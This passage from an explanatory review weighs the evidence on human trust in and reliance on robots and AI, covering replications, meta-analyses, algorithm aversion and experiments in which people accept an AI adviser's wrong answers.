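The sample is large enough to support the claim that nearly everyone follows the robot under the study's conditions. All 26 participants followed it, which gives a 95% interval of 87% to 100% for the true rate. The evidence that an earlier failure makes no difference is much weaker, because it comes from comparing 13 people who saw the robot fail with 13 who did not. A result of 13 out of 13 is compatible with a true rate as low as 75%, so a failure could stop a quarter of people from following the robot without this study detecting it.

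Everyone had a robot guide, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have followed a lit sign or a stranger in a vest just as readily. A bigger sample would not have solved this problem. The participants were also volunteers in a researcher's building, and may have assumed that the robot was part of the safety plan or that the fire was not real. Whether they followed the robot is also a measure of reliance, not trust.

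Wagner, Robinette and Howard, three members of the original team, later reviewed their trust experiments in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (2019). They reported that the results partly support and partly conflict with their framework, and discussed how hard trust is to study. A useful repeat would add a group with an ordinary exit sign and a robot whose mistakes vary in severity, so that not everyone follows the robot. Staging a convincing fire is expensive and frightens people, which may be why nobody has run such a study.

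### The comparison with social science

Social scientists have much better replication figures for their own field. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the replications from SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Teams tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They used the original materials where possible, put each design through peer review and preregistered it.

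The usual standard for replication is a significant result in the same direction, and 49% of the papers met it. Another 10% produced a significant result in the opposite direction. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. For a comparison of two equal groups, that is equivalent to a fall from d = 0.52 (a medium effect) to d = 0.20 (a small one). Results were similar in psychology, the discipline closest to research on trust, where 49% of the papers replicated and the median correlation fell from 0.29 to 0.11.

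The replications had a median of 545 participants, compared with 206 in the original studies. Tyner and colleagues estimated that the replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect effects as large as those originally reported. But a study with 545 people has only about 65% power to detect a true correlation of 0.10. Some replications may therefore have failed because the effect is real but much smaller than the original paper claimed.

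Part of the decline was inevitable because the project selected only positive results, which luck tends to inflate. However, the project had few other results to choose from. When the team listed every claim in a subsample of 200 papers, 90% of the 3,066 claims were significant.

If effects in trust research shrink in the same way, a medium effect in a published robot study will often turn out to be about d = 0.20. Detecting an effect of that size takes about 390 people per group, nearly twice as many as in the largest study by Ullman, Aladia and Malle.

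### Why the success rate ranges from 29% to 75%

Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria for a successful replication, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the criterion. In a hypothetical example, an original study with 42 people reports d = 0.70 (95% interval 0.08 to 1.32), and a replication with 200 people finds d = 0.20 (95% interval −0.08 to 0.48). The replication fails if its result must be statistically significant, because its interval includes zero, but it succeeds if its estimate only has to fall within the original study's interval.

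| Criterion | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Is the replication significant? | Its interval includes zero | Failure |
| Is the original estimate inside the replication's interval? | 0.70 is above 0.48 | Failure |
| Is the replication's estimate inside the original's interval? | 0.20 is between 0.08 and 1.32 | Success |
| Are the two studies significant when combined? | Combined d = 0.29, interval 0.03 to 0.54 | Success |

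The second criterion gave the lowest rate in SCORE and the fourth gave the highest. The fourth is lenient because it counts the original study as evidence for its own finding, including any inflation in its estimate. The third is easier to meet when the original study was small, because a small study has a wide interval that almost any new estimate will fall into. The rates also differ partly because most of the criteria could not be applied to every paper, so the percentages cover slightly different sets of papers.

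*There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study* (2026), a post on Daniel Lakens's blog, argues that a replication should address the same question as the original study. Researchers usually claim that an effect exists in a certain direction, and often treat its size as part of the claim. A replication should therefore use the original study's rule for significance and test whether the two effect sizes differ meaningfully. According to the post, the other 11 measures are legitimate but answer different questions.

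This is sensible, but the two tests can disagree, and significance depends on the size of the replication. With 10,000 people, an effect of d = 0.06 would count as a successful replication. An effect that small would change almost nobody's decisions, so someone designing a system for human oversight needs to know the effect size more than whether the replication succeeded.

### Why there is no such rate for robot studies

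The success rate in the earlier table is not an estimate of how many robot studies would replicate, because the studies were not chosen at random. Ullman, Aladia and Malle repeated a study because they doubted it, and Irfan and colleagues repeated one because they needed a baseline. Even SCORE, which drew papers at random from 62 journals, was limited to replications that were feasible, and its teams started on 198 of 1,500 eligible papers.

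The robot set is also small, with only seven research projects including the repeat by Laban, and two of them clearly succeeded. Even if these seven were a random sample, the 95% interval for the true success rate would run from 4% to 71%. That range includes SCORE's 49%, so robot studies could be about as replicable as the rest of social science, or considerably less. *Towards Conducting Non-Trivial, Multi-Site Replication Studies of Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2024), a workshop page from the robotics conference IEEE RO-MAN, calls the size of the problem "yet unknown".

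### False positives, different robots or changed times

The failed replication by Ullman, Aladia and Malle is the only one best explained by the original finding being a false positive or a negligibly small effect. They used the same robot as the original study and far more people, and their other two studies had consistent results. Most of the other failures can be explained more simply by their own sample sizes.

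When a conceptual replication fails, differences between the robots are a possible cause. Robots are often expensive one-off prototypes whose software will not run elsewhere, so many teams have to use a different model. The original researchers can then blame the new robot's face, voice or speed for the failure. *Crisis Ahead?* points out that without a theory of which features matter, the list of such differences is almost endless, and the original claim becomes impossible to refute. Researchers can avoid this problem by naming the feature in advance and varying it within a single study. With the software that Strait and colleagues built, every site had the same robot doing the same things, so differences between robots are much harder to blame.

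The effect of changing times is harder to test. In many older experiments, participants knew robots only from films and were meeting one for the first time. *Crisis Ahead?* suggests that their reactions may not recur as robots become more common. The best-known evidence is a 2023 direct replication by Heyselaar, which tested the 1990s theory that people treat computers as social actors, for example by being polite to them. Participants no longer treated desktop computers that way. Heyselaar suggested that the theory may hold only for technology that is still new.

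The novelty explanation is plausible, but a replication three decades later would also fail if the original effect had never existed. The null result of Leichtmann and Nitsch is weak evidence against it. A humanoid robot was new to most people in 2020, yet their study found no significant social desirability effect, though it could have missed a modest one. A better test would have people do the same task with a desktop computer, a chatbot and a robot, and compare daily users of each machine with people who rarely use it. If novelty matters, the effect should appear with unfamiliar machines and fade with experience.

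In SCORE, replication rates did not differ significantly by year of publication. This gives no clear evidence that findings become less replicable with age, though all the papers came from a single decade. Reactions to AI may well change faster than the average finding in social science. Participants in a 2019 experiment on whether people follow a computer's advice had never used a modern chatbot, and if the result failed to replicate now, the reason might be that people have since gained experience with chatbots.

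### The Many Robots plan

Organisers of two workshops at the RO-MAN conference want to settle such questions with a project called Many Robots, modelled on Many Labs, a series of projects in which dozens of psychology laboratories ran the same experiments. IEEE RO-MAN's *Best Practices for Enabling Reproducible & Replicable Studies in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a planned "playbook" for running replications at many sites, with real robots and broad samples of participants. It lists four open problems: which studies to repeat, which robots to use, how to get many sites to take part, and how to persuade the original researchers to cooperate.

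The 2025 workshop concentrated on the first. Critics of similar projects in other fields complained that organisers picked studies because they were famous, easy to run or likely to succeed. The Many Robots organisers want the research community to choose studies by how much repeating them would teach. *How can we make sound replication decisions* (Davis-Stober et al., 2025) makes the same case for science in general, since time and money for replications are limited. By that standard, the evacuation experiment is an obvious candidate, because people draw large conclusions from it and nobody has checked it.

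Cooperation may be the hardest of the four. In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins describes emailing many researchers for their data and materials. About a fifth replied within a day and sent them, mostly academics in economics, management and business. Most of the others never answered, and computer scientists were the least responsive. This is one person's experience with unsolicited requests. But a team that cannot get the original materials has to guess at the procedure, and a failure to replicate could then be due to a wrong guess.

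## What meta-analyses show, and what they inherit

Direct replications are rare, so researchers usually combine existing studies in a meta-analysis to get a firmer answer. Pooling reduces chance error, but it can't remove a bias that the studies share, and an average can hide large differences between settings. The most dependable pooled result is that people working with AI usually do better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Pooled evidence about what makes people trust AI, or when they prefer it to a human, is weaker.

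### How studies are weighted

A meta-analysis gives more weight to more precise studies. In the simplest version, a study's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error. For two groups of n people, the standard error is about √(2/n), so the weight is about n/2. A study with 100 people per group counts five times as much as one with 20.

A fixed-effect model assumes that every study estimates the same true effect. Trust studies use different systems, tasks and participants, so their true effects probably differ. A *random-effects* model therefore adds the variance of the true effect across studies, τ², to each study's own error variance. If τ = 0.3, the total is 0.02 + 0.09 = 0.11 for the study with 100 participants per group and 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19 for the study with 20. The larger study then gets 1.7 times the weight of the smaller one, instead of 5 times. When journals favour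 significant results, small studies overstate effects the most, so giving them more relative weight can raise an already inflated average.

Most meta-analyses report heterogeneity as I², the percentage of the variation between results that chance does not explain. I² does not show how much the true effects differ, because it also rises with sample size. If the true effects have a standard deviation (τ) of 0.3, I² is about 47% when every study has 20 people per group and 90% when every study has 200.

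A *prediction interval* is more useful to a designer, because it gives the range in which the true effect in a new setting will probably fall. The approximate 95% interval is

average ± 1.96 × √(τ² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of the average. Suppose the average is 0.40, its standard error is 0.05 and τ = 0.3. The confidence interval for the average runs from 0.30 to 0.50, but the prediction interval runs from −0.20 to 1.00. A display that clearly helps on average could still do harm in one particular hospital.

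### A precise average of inflated results

Here are three invented studies of whether explanations raise trust. The true effect is d = 0.25 in all of them.

| Study | People per group | Estimate (d) | Significant? | Published? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.80 | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| B | 50 | 0.45 | Yes | Yes | 25 |
| C | 100 | 0.10 | No | No | 50 |

A reader who finds only A and B calculates an average of (10 × 0.80 + 25 × 0.45) / 35 = 0.55. With C included, the average is 0.29, close to the truth.

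If the same pattern occurs ten times, there are 20 published studies and ten unpublished ones. The published average is still 0.55, but its 95% interval shrinks from 0.22–0.88 to 0.45–0.65 and no longer includes the true effect. As *Crisis Ahead?* points out, a team that tries to replicate the pooled effect will probably find a smaller one.

Researchers look for this problem by checking whether less precise studies report larger effects, as A does compared with B. They plot each effect against its standard error in a *funnel plot*, which should be symmetrical if no results are missing, and test for asymmetry with *Egger's regression*. Asymmetry can also have other causes, such as small studies using stronger manipulations. When there are only a few studies, a symmetrical plot is weak evidence that no results are missing, because the test has low power.

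### Trust in robots and in AI

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) pooled 11 papers that reported experiments and 10 that reported correlations. In the experiments, the factors that researchers varied changed trust by an average of d = 0.71. This figure is hard to interpret because it averages the effects of factors as different as a robot's error rate, its size and the task.

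The published interval for the average, 0.53 to 0.89, is about what sampling error alone would give. Allowing for the reported differences between studies widens it to roughly 0.41 to 1.01. The same figures imply a prediction interval from about −0.13 to 1.55, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of any one feature.

The best-known conclusion is that a robot's performance affects trust more than anything else about it. Performance had an effect of 0.71, compared with 0.47 for attributes such as appearance and proximity, but the performance figure comes from only two experiments. The correlations show the same pattern, at 0.34 for performance and 0.03 for attributes, each based on five studies. Patton and Wickens also found that more reliable automation earns higher trust ratings. It is therefore credible that better performance increases trust, but the size of the effect is not well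 established, especially since Hancock and colleagues report no test for publication bias.

The meta-analysis found little evidence that characteristics of the person matter. Across seven correlational studies, their average correlation with trust was 0.09 (interval 0.00 to 0.19). The experimental average of −0.02 comes from only two experiments, with effects of 0.01 and −0.88. That average is possible only if the first experiment carried about 97% of the weight. This would leave about 7 of the 202 participants for the second, so one of the figures may be wrong.

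*Evolving Trust in Robots*, a 2021 update by Hancock and others, identified significant factors in all three categories: the person, the robot and the context. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a meta-analysis of 65 articles by Kaplan and colleagues, used the same categories and found that all three predicted trust in AI. It also found that some of the influential factors, such as how humanlike a system seems, have nothing to do with how well it performs. Later reviews, including *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, still organise the subject this way. The categories are so broad that a designer who knows each contains a significant effect still does not know what to change.

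### People with AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers performance instead of trust. It includes 106 experiments that reported how well people and the AI each performed alone and how well they performed together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their first analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier work. Both analyses use Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a slight correction for small samples.

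| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Together, compared with people alone** | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Experiments | 106 | 451 |
| I² | 94% | 93% |
| Do smaller studies report larger effects? | Yes (p = .002) | Yes (p < .001) |
| **Together, compared with the better of the two alone** | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Experiments | 106 | 54 |
| I² | 98% | 94% |
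| Do smaller studies report larger effects? | No clear sign (p = .44) | No clear sign (p = .098) |

The gain over people alone is probably real, but both analyses probably overestimate it. The 2024 analysis did not correct for bias. The 2026 researchers used *trim-and-fill*, which estimates how many studies are missing from one side of the funnel plot, and it estimated that none were missing. They acknowledge that this does not rule out bias, because Egger's regression still found a lopsided plot. If the gain shrank as much as the typical effect in the SCORE replications of social science, about 0.2 would remain.

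Publication bias is less likely to explain why human-AI combinations performed worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that journals prefer to publish successful combinations, so bias should have hidden this shortfall. That is reasonable, although a striking failure can also appeal to journals.

The comparison adds a small bias. If people and the AI are equally good, the measured human score will sometimes exceed the AI's by chance, and the researchers then use that inflated score as the baseline. With 30 people per group, this sets the baseline too high by about 0.07 on average. The bias disappears when one side is clearly better, so it could explain some of the −0.23 but not most.

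In the 2026 update, the shortfall appeared again in newer studies of generative AI, which makes another possible objection, that the shortfall is limited to older AI, much weaker. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee AI systems, points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023. The new estimate is not very stable, since excluding eight outlying experiments reduces it from −0.35 to −0.20, although it is still significant. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, and they may not be typical of the rest.

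AI agents did nearly all the work for the update, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. An AI model from a different company checked 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and it found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers also checked 30 papers per stage. These checks are small, but errors in copying numbers are unlikely to explain the main results.

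The benefit of combining people with AI varies by task, which averages don't show. One experiment in the 2024 analysis used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy for several tasks. People detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. They classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone.

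The pooled data show the same split. The combination fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better alone, and beat people by 0.46 where people were better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when the AI is wrong. The positive figure deserves more caution than the negative one because it compares the combination with people alone, and that comparison shows signs of publication bias.

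Two more hopeful findings have much less evidence behind them:

- On tasks such as writing or making images, the 2024 average was +0.19, but this came from 34 of the 370 effects and its interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48.
- Assigning separate parts of a task to the person and the AI gave +0.22 in 2024, from only three experiments, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. The 2026 update also links dividing the work to better results (p = .031), but it tested many such factors without correcting for their number.

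Even the firm result does not show that human oversight is useless, because average performance treats all errors alike. Suppose an AI working alone makes ten errors in 100 decisions, and one of them does as much damage as 50 ordinary errors. If a human reviewer catches that error but introduces five ordinary ones, accuracy falls from 90% to 86%, but total damage falls from the equivalent of 59 ordinary errors to 14. Neither analysis measures whether people catch the errors that matter most.

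### Artificial and human partners

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) examines whether people respond differently to artificial and human partners that perform equally well. The artificial partners included chatbots, robots and virtual humans. The review covers 162 studies, 146 of which had usable numbers, and pools the results separately for 23 kinds of response. The table shows six of these, and a negative number means a lower score for the artificial partner.

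| Response | Studies | Difference (g) | 95% interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance and risk-taking | 18 | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 61% |
| Trust | 25 | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 77% |
| Perceived competence | 23 | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 78% |
| Responsibility for outcomes | 12 | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 | 82% |
| Helping and sharing | 9 | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 22% |
| Moral concern | 8 | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 0% |

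Although artificial partners performed equally well, people rated them as less competent but relied on them about as much. This is more evidence that ratings don't always match behaviour. For reliance, the data were about 13 times more likely if there is no average difference than if there is one. For trust, the ratio was only about three, so trust in artificial partners may be slightly lower.

Although the average difference in reliance between partners is zero, the published figures imply that in a new setting it could be nearly half a standard deviation in either direction.

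The findings on helping and moral concern are the most consistent, but they were not tested for publication bias. Zhou and colleagues ran those tests only on outcomes with at least ten studies, where they found little sign of bias. Helping had nine studies and moral concern had eight. Their consistent results suggest low heterogeneity, but similar studies with null results may still have gone unpublished.

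The finding on responsibility comes mostly from imagined situations. In nine studies where people read about an AI partner, they assigned it much less responsibility than a human (−0.63). In the three studies with a real interaction, the difference was −0.19 and not significant. People may assign blame differently after working with an AI system than after reading about its mistake.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

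Two well-known papers seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether people prefer algorithms to human judgement. In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey used forecasting tasks such as predicting how well business students would do. Participants first watched either a statistical model, a person, both or neither make forecasts. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model perform, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human.

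In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked participants to make an estimate, such as a person's weight from a photograph or a song's place in the charts, and then gave them advice. They told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The preference weakened when the alternative was their own judgement instead of another person's. It also weakened among people who make forecasts for a living, who were less accurate because they discounted the advice.

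| | Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey | Logg, Minson and Moore |
|---|---|---|
| Had people seen the algorithm make mistakes? | Yes, in the groups that avoided it | No |
| What was the alternative? | Their own or another person's forecasts | Usually another person's advice |
| What did researchers measure? | An all-or-nothing choice | How far an estimate moved |

These results are compatible, because people can give an untested algorithm more credit than they give a stranger and still stop using it after watching it fail. The word "aversion" causes some of the confusion, because later researchers also use it for any preference for humans, even when no one has seen the algorithm make a mistake.

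Later experiments support this reading. *Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) did not replicate a general preference for human advice, but it found that after receiving bad advice, people reduced their use of automated advice significantly more than their use of human advice. *Who is the expert?* (Hou and Jung, 2021) produced algorithm appreciation in one experiment and aversion in another by changing only how the human and the algorithm were described. People favored an algorithm presented as capable over an ordinary person, and a human expert over a vaguely described algorithm.

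### When each appears in the pooled evidence

Xin Qin and colleagues tried to reconcile the two literatures in *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025). According to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no — even when AI is right* (2025), they pooled 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. They theorize that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. Coders rated each task on both points. MIT Sloan cites forecasting a product's sales as a typical task where people prefer AI.

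The paper's supplement splits the tasks at the median rating and reports the following averages. Positive numbers mean a preference for AI. The prediction intervals cover 80% of settings.

| Rated capability of AI | Need for personal treatment | Average (d) | 80% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.20 | −0.26 to 0.66 |
| High | High | −0.36 | −0.88 to 0.15 |
| Low | High | −0.40 | −1.15 to 0.35 |
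| Low | Low | −0.70 | −1.87 to 0.46 |

The pattern is fairly robust. All four averages kept their signs both when Qin and colleagues removed eight outliers and when they dropped studies of below-median quality. But the pattern predicts individual settings poorly. Even in the group most favourable to AI, the figures imply that people would prefer the human in more than a quarter of settings.

The explanation is less certain than the pattern. Tasks were not randomly assigned to the four groups, so other differences between the tasks may contribute to the pattern. It is not very surprising that people prefer AI for tasks where coders think it is more capable. The more informative finding is that even capable AI loses its advantage when people want personal treatment.

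Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effects from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion of d = −0.21. They argue that resistance to AI depends heavily on context, is changing quickly and often reflects how researchers study it. The 95% prediction interval runs from −1.20 to 0.78, which strongly supports the first point. The average was −0.27 when the alternative was a human expert and 0.01 when it was an ordinary person. This fits Hou and Jung's result and helps explain why Logg, Minson and Moore, who mostly compared algorithms with ordinary people, did not find aversion.

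Average aversion to AI weakened from −0.42 in 2015–2019 to −0.12 from 2020 onwards. This may reflect growing familiarity with AI or different tasks in the later studies. About 90% of all effects came from studies that presented the AI only in text, and 85% did not measure behaviour. The pooled evidence is therefore mainly about what people say they would prefer.

The two syntheses have conflicting results for robots. MIT Sloan reports that people were more favourable to physical robots than to algorithms without a body. In the data behind the −0.21 average, robots drew by far the most negative response, at −0.83. That figure comes from only 13 of the 440 effects, so it is weak evidence that people are especially averse to robots.

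Neither synthesis sorts studies by whether participants had seen the AI make a mistake, although this was the central condition in the 2015 experiments. The claim that people punish an AI's errors more than a human's therefore still depends on individual experiments like the one by Prahl and Van Swol.

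## Online experiments on accepting wrong AI advice

In the larger online experiments, people often accept around half of an AI system's wrong answers, and more when they are unsure of their own answers. After learning the right answers, they become warier of a system with a bad record and less wary of one with a good record. Explanations that make an error easy to see lead people to accept fewer wrong answers, but other explanations can lead them to accept more. Making people think before they accept advice helps them reject errors, but the direct evidence comes mostly from one experiment, which found no gain in overall accuracy.

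### Advisers with good and bad records

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) report four preregistered experiments on how people respond to an AI adviser's track record.

1. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard, and average accuracy was about 49%, no better than guessing.
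2. Each person discussed four of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each, then answered again. The adviser was a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.
3. Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation and others did not.
4. In a fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's original answer. The main outcome was how often people switched to the adviser's answer.

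In Experiments 1 and 2, the fifth question was one the participant had been very unsure about. In Experiment 3, it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. Some participants in Experiment 3 had no conversations and saw only a one-line hint naming the adviser's answer.

The table shows how often people switched in the fifth round. The intervals are calculated from the published percentages and group sizes, assuming the groups in Experiment 3 were equal in size.

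| Experiment | Right answers shown? | People compared | Adviser previously always right | Adviser previously always wrong | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, unsure | Yes | 76 | 95% | 61% | 34 (17 to 51) |
| 2, unsure | No | 84 | 90% | 89% | 1 (−12 to 15) |
| 3, confident and correct | Yes | 106 | 67% | 21% | 46 (29 to 63) |
| 3, confident and correct | No | 97 | 38% | 48% | −10 (−30 to 10) |
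| 3, hint only | Yes | 103 | 25% | 6% | 19 (5 to 33) |
| 3, hint only | No | 114 | 19% | 16% | 3 (−11 to 17) |

People learned from the adviser's record only when they saw the right answers. Without that feedback, almost half gave up a correct answer they had been nearly certain of to follow an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row. Experiment 3 gives stronger evidence than Experiment 1 because unsure people often change their minds anyway. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of people in Experiment 1 would have switched by chance, compared with 3% in Experiment 3.

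The results without feedback are less precise than they look. In Experiment 2, nearly everyone switched, which left little room for a difference. In Experiment 3, the interval is consistent with the adviser with the perfect record being up to 10 points more persuasive, but not with an effect near the 46 points seen with feedback. The difference between the two feedback conditions was also highly significant.

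### A good record lets errors through

The adviser's last answer in Experiment 3 was wrong for everyone, so every participant who accepted it made an error. When the adviser had a perfect record, feedback raised acceptance of this wrong answer from 38% to 67%, an increase of 29 points (interval 10 to 48). When the adviser had a bad record, feedback lowered acceptance by about as much, from 48% to 21%, a decrease of 27 points (interval 9 to 45).

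It makes sense to rely more on an adviser that is usually right. But an AI system in real use will normally have a good record, so showing people its results could make them less likely to catch its rare errors.

Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in these systems starts high and is more easily lost than gained. They use "trust" to mean switching answers, which is a form of reliance. Their conclusion fits Experiments 1 and 2, where acceptance could hardly have risen. It fits Experiment 3 less well, because people relied much more on the adviser when they knew it had been right.

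Participants noticed more than their choices suggest. In Experiment 3, which gave no feedback, they switched to the adviser's answer in 81% of early disagreements when the adviser was right and in 48% when it was wrong. So they could resist individual errors to some extent, but this did not make them more sceptical of the same adviser later. In Experiment 1, which gave feedback, participants rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% still switched to its last answer. They thought it about equally likely that the adviser was making honest mistakes and that someone had told it to mislead them.

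### Human advisers

Meta-analyses have not settled whether people punish an AI's errors more than a human's, but Experiment 4 offers some evidence. In it, 263 American adults recruited online took advice from either a language model or another participant. The adviser had been right in either all four earlier conversations or only two, and everyone saw the right answers.

With an AI adviser, 90% of participants switched in the last round after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one, a difference of 35 points (22 to 48). With a human adviser, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference of 6 points (−12 to 24). Errors therefore reduced the AI's influence much more than the human's, as in the experiment by Prahl and Van Swol. But the AI with a mixed record was about as persuasive as the human with a perfect record.

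This may be partly because the human advisers explained even correct answers poorly, which gave people little reason to credit them. They wrote messages about a quarter as long as the AI's and often did not understand the answer they had to defend. When arguing for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI.

### Does arguing for the truth help?

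People could do reasonably well without feedback if true claims were easier to defend than false ones, but there is limited evidence that they are. In Experiment 1, people switched slightly less often when the adviser was right (76%) than when it was wrong (82%), a difference well within chance. In Experiment 4, human advisers persuaded 65% of people of true answers and 33% of false ones. The AI persuaded 78% and 63%, a difference just short of statistical significance.

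Participants' confidence in their own answers seems to explain the difference between experiments. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which an AI adviser disagreed with the participant and its record could not have influenced whether it was right. True claims had an advantage over false ones of about one percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their own answer, and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. The analysis was exploratory, and part of the advantage arose because the AI sometimes stopped defending a false answer.

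Even if this advantage is real, it would offer limited protection. People usually ask an AI about things they are unsure of, and 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Alignment researchers' debate experiments test more structured ways to help people choose correct answers over wrong ones.

### How far the results reach

Some of the tests used very few people. In Experiment 1, an adviser with a perfect record persuaded 96% of 24 people of a false answer (interval 80% to 99%), and an adviser with a mixed record persuaded 71% of 21 people (50% to 86%). The tests of whether the truth advantage depended on the adviser's record had only about 20 people in each group, and one was significant in the opposite direction from the researchers' prediction. In Experiment 3, the eight groups had 39 to 61 people each, enough to detect the 46-point gap but not a gap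 of 10 or 15 points.

The effect of feedback is better established than the failure to learn without it. The effect appeared in three experiments, with students and with older adults, and with two OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The failure to learn without feedback appeared in two experiments, both with students at one American university. One team ran all the experiments, and newer models have since replaced both models it used.

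The advisers also differed from ordinary AI assistants, which make errors without being told to defend them. These advisers argued for assigned answers and disagreed with every participant in the last round. Participants earned nothing extra for being right, and each had only five short conversations with their adviser.

An independent experiment found that people often give up correct answers under more ordinary conditions. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered 20 questions about meal planning for diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, they abandoned 94 of the 203 answers they had first got right (46%). When it was right, they corrected a similar share of their wrong answers, 200 of 481 (42%).

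In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people accepted wrong advice somewhat more often, but that count includes mistakes they might have made without the advice.

### Search answers with bad links

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger preregistered experiment but measured stated trust rather than reliance. They showed 4,927 American adults Google's AI-generated answers to nine search queries, on topics such as inflation and vaccines. Participants rated each answer on a seven-point scale for accuracy, completeness and similar qualities. The researchers kept the wording of the answers the same for everyone and varied what appeared around it.

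Adding reference links raised trust by 0.09 points (interval 0.05 to 0.13), a very small effect of roughly d = 0.08. The study could detect it only because each group had around 800 people who each rated nine answers.

The researchers report that links raise trust even when they are invalid. They tested this by replacing one link in some of the answers with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust was 0.02 points lower for those answers (interval −0.05 to 0.01), so a bad link reduced trust very little, if at all. But the text of the answer stayed the same, and participants could discover the bad link only by clicking it. The result suggests that people rarely check links or don't much mind a bad one, though it does not show that links lead people to believe false answers.

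The published standard errors for comparisons between groups do not account for each person giving nine ratings, so the confidence intervals are too narrow. Li and Aral also ran a check that randomly reshuffled the group assignments, and the effect of adding links remained significant. The paper's other main result, that people trust AI search less than traditional search, was a difference of only 0.04 points and was no longer significant in this check.

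Marking uncertain passages in colour had a larger effect, lowering trust by 0.16 points (0.12 to 0.20). The experiment did not measure whether people became better at telling sound passages from unsound ones, so it can't show whether the marking helped. People who trusted an answer more spent less time on the page, but only about one second less for each point of trust. Trust explained about 0.1% of the variation in time spent.

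### When explanations hide an error

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested researchers' long-held assumption that explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes. In four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but some also saw the model's formula, including how many dollars it added for each bathroom.

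People would have done better on ordinary apartments if they had followed the model more closely. Seeing the formula of a simple two-factor model did not lead them to follow it more closely than they followed a more complex model shown as a black box.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced this apartment far too high. People who could see the formula corrected the error less than those who could not. The difference, calculated from the published statistics, was d = 0.19 (0.06 to 0.31) in Experiment 1 and d = 0.34 (0.18 to 0.50) in Experiment 2, which repeated the design with lower prices and new participants. The combined estimate is about d = 0.25 (0.15 to 0.34).

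These comparisons included around 1,000 and 600 people, so low power is not a concern, but the result comes from one unusual apartment. A real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms produced no significant difference on the same measure in either experiment. People may react differently to other kinds of error.

In later experiments, the researchers added a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and the harm from seeing the formula essentially disappeared. This was probably because the formula had given people so much to read that, without the note, they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms.

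Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested AI explanations on tasks in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), the explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong, even when humans had written the explanations.

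### When explanations expose an error

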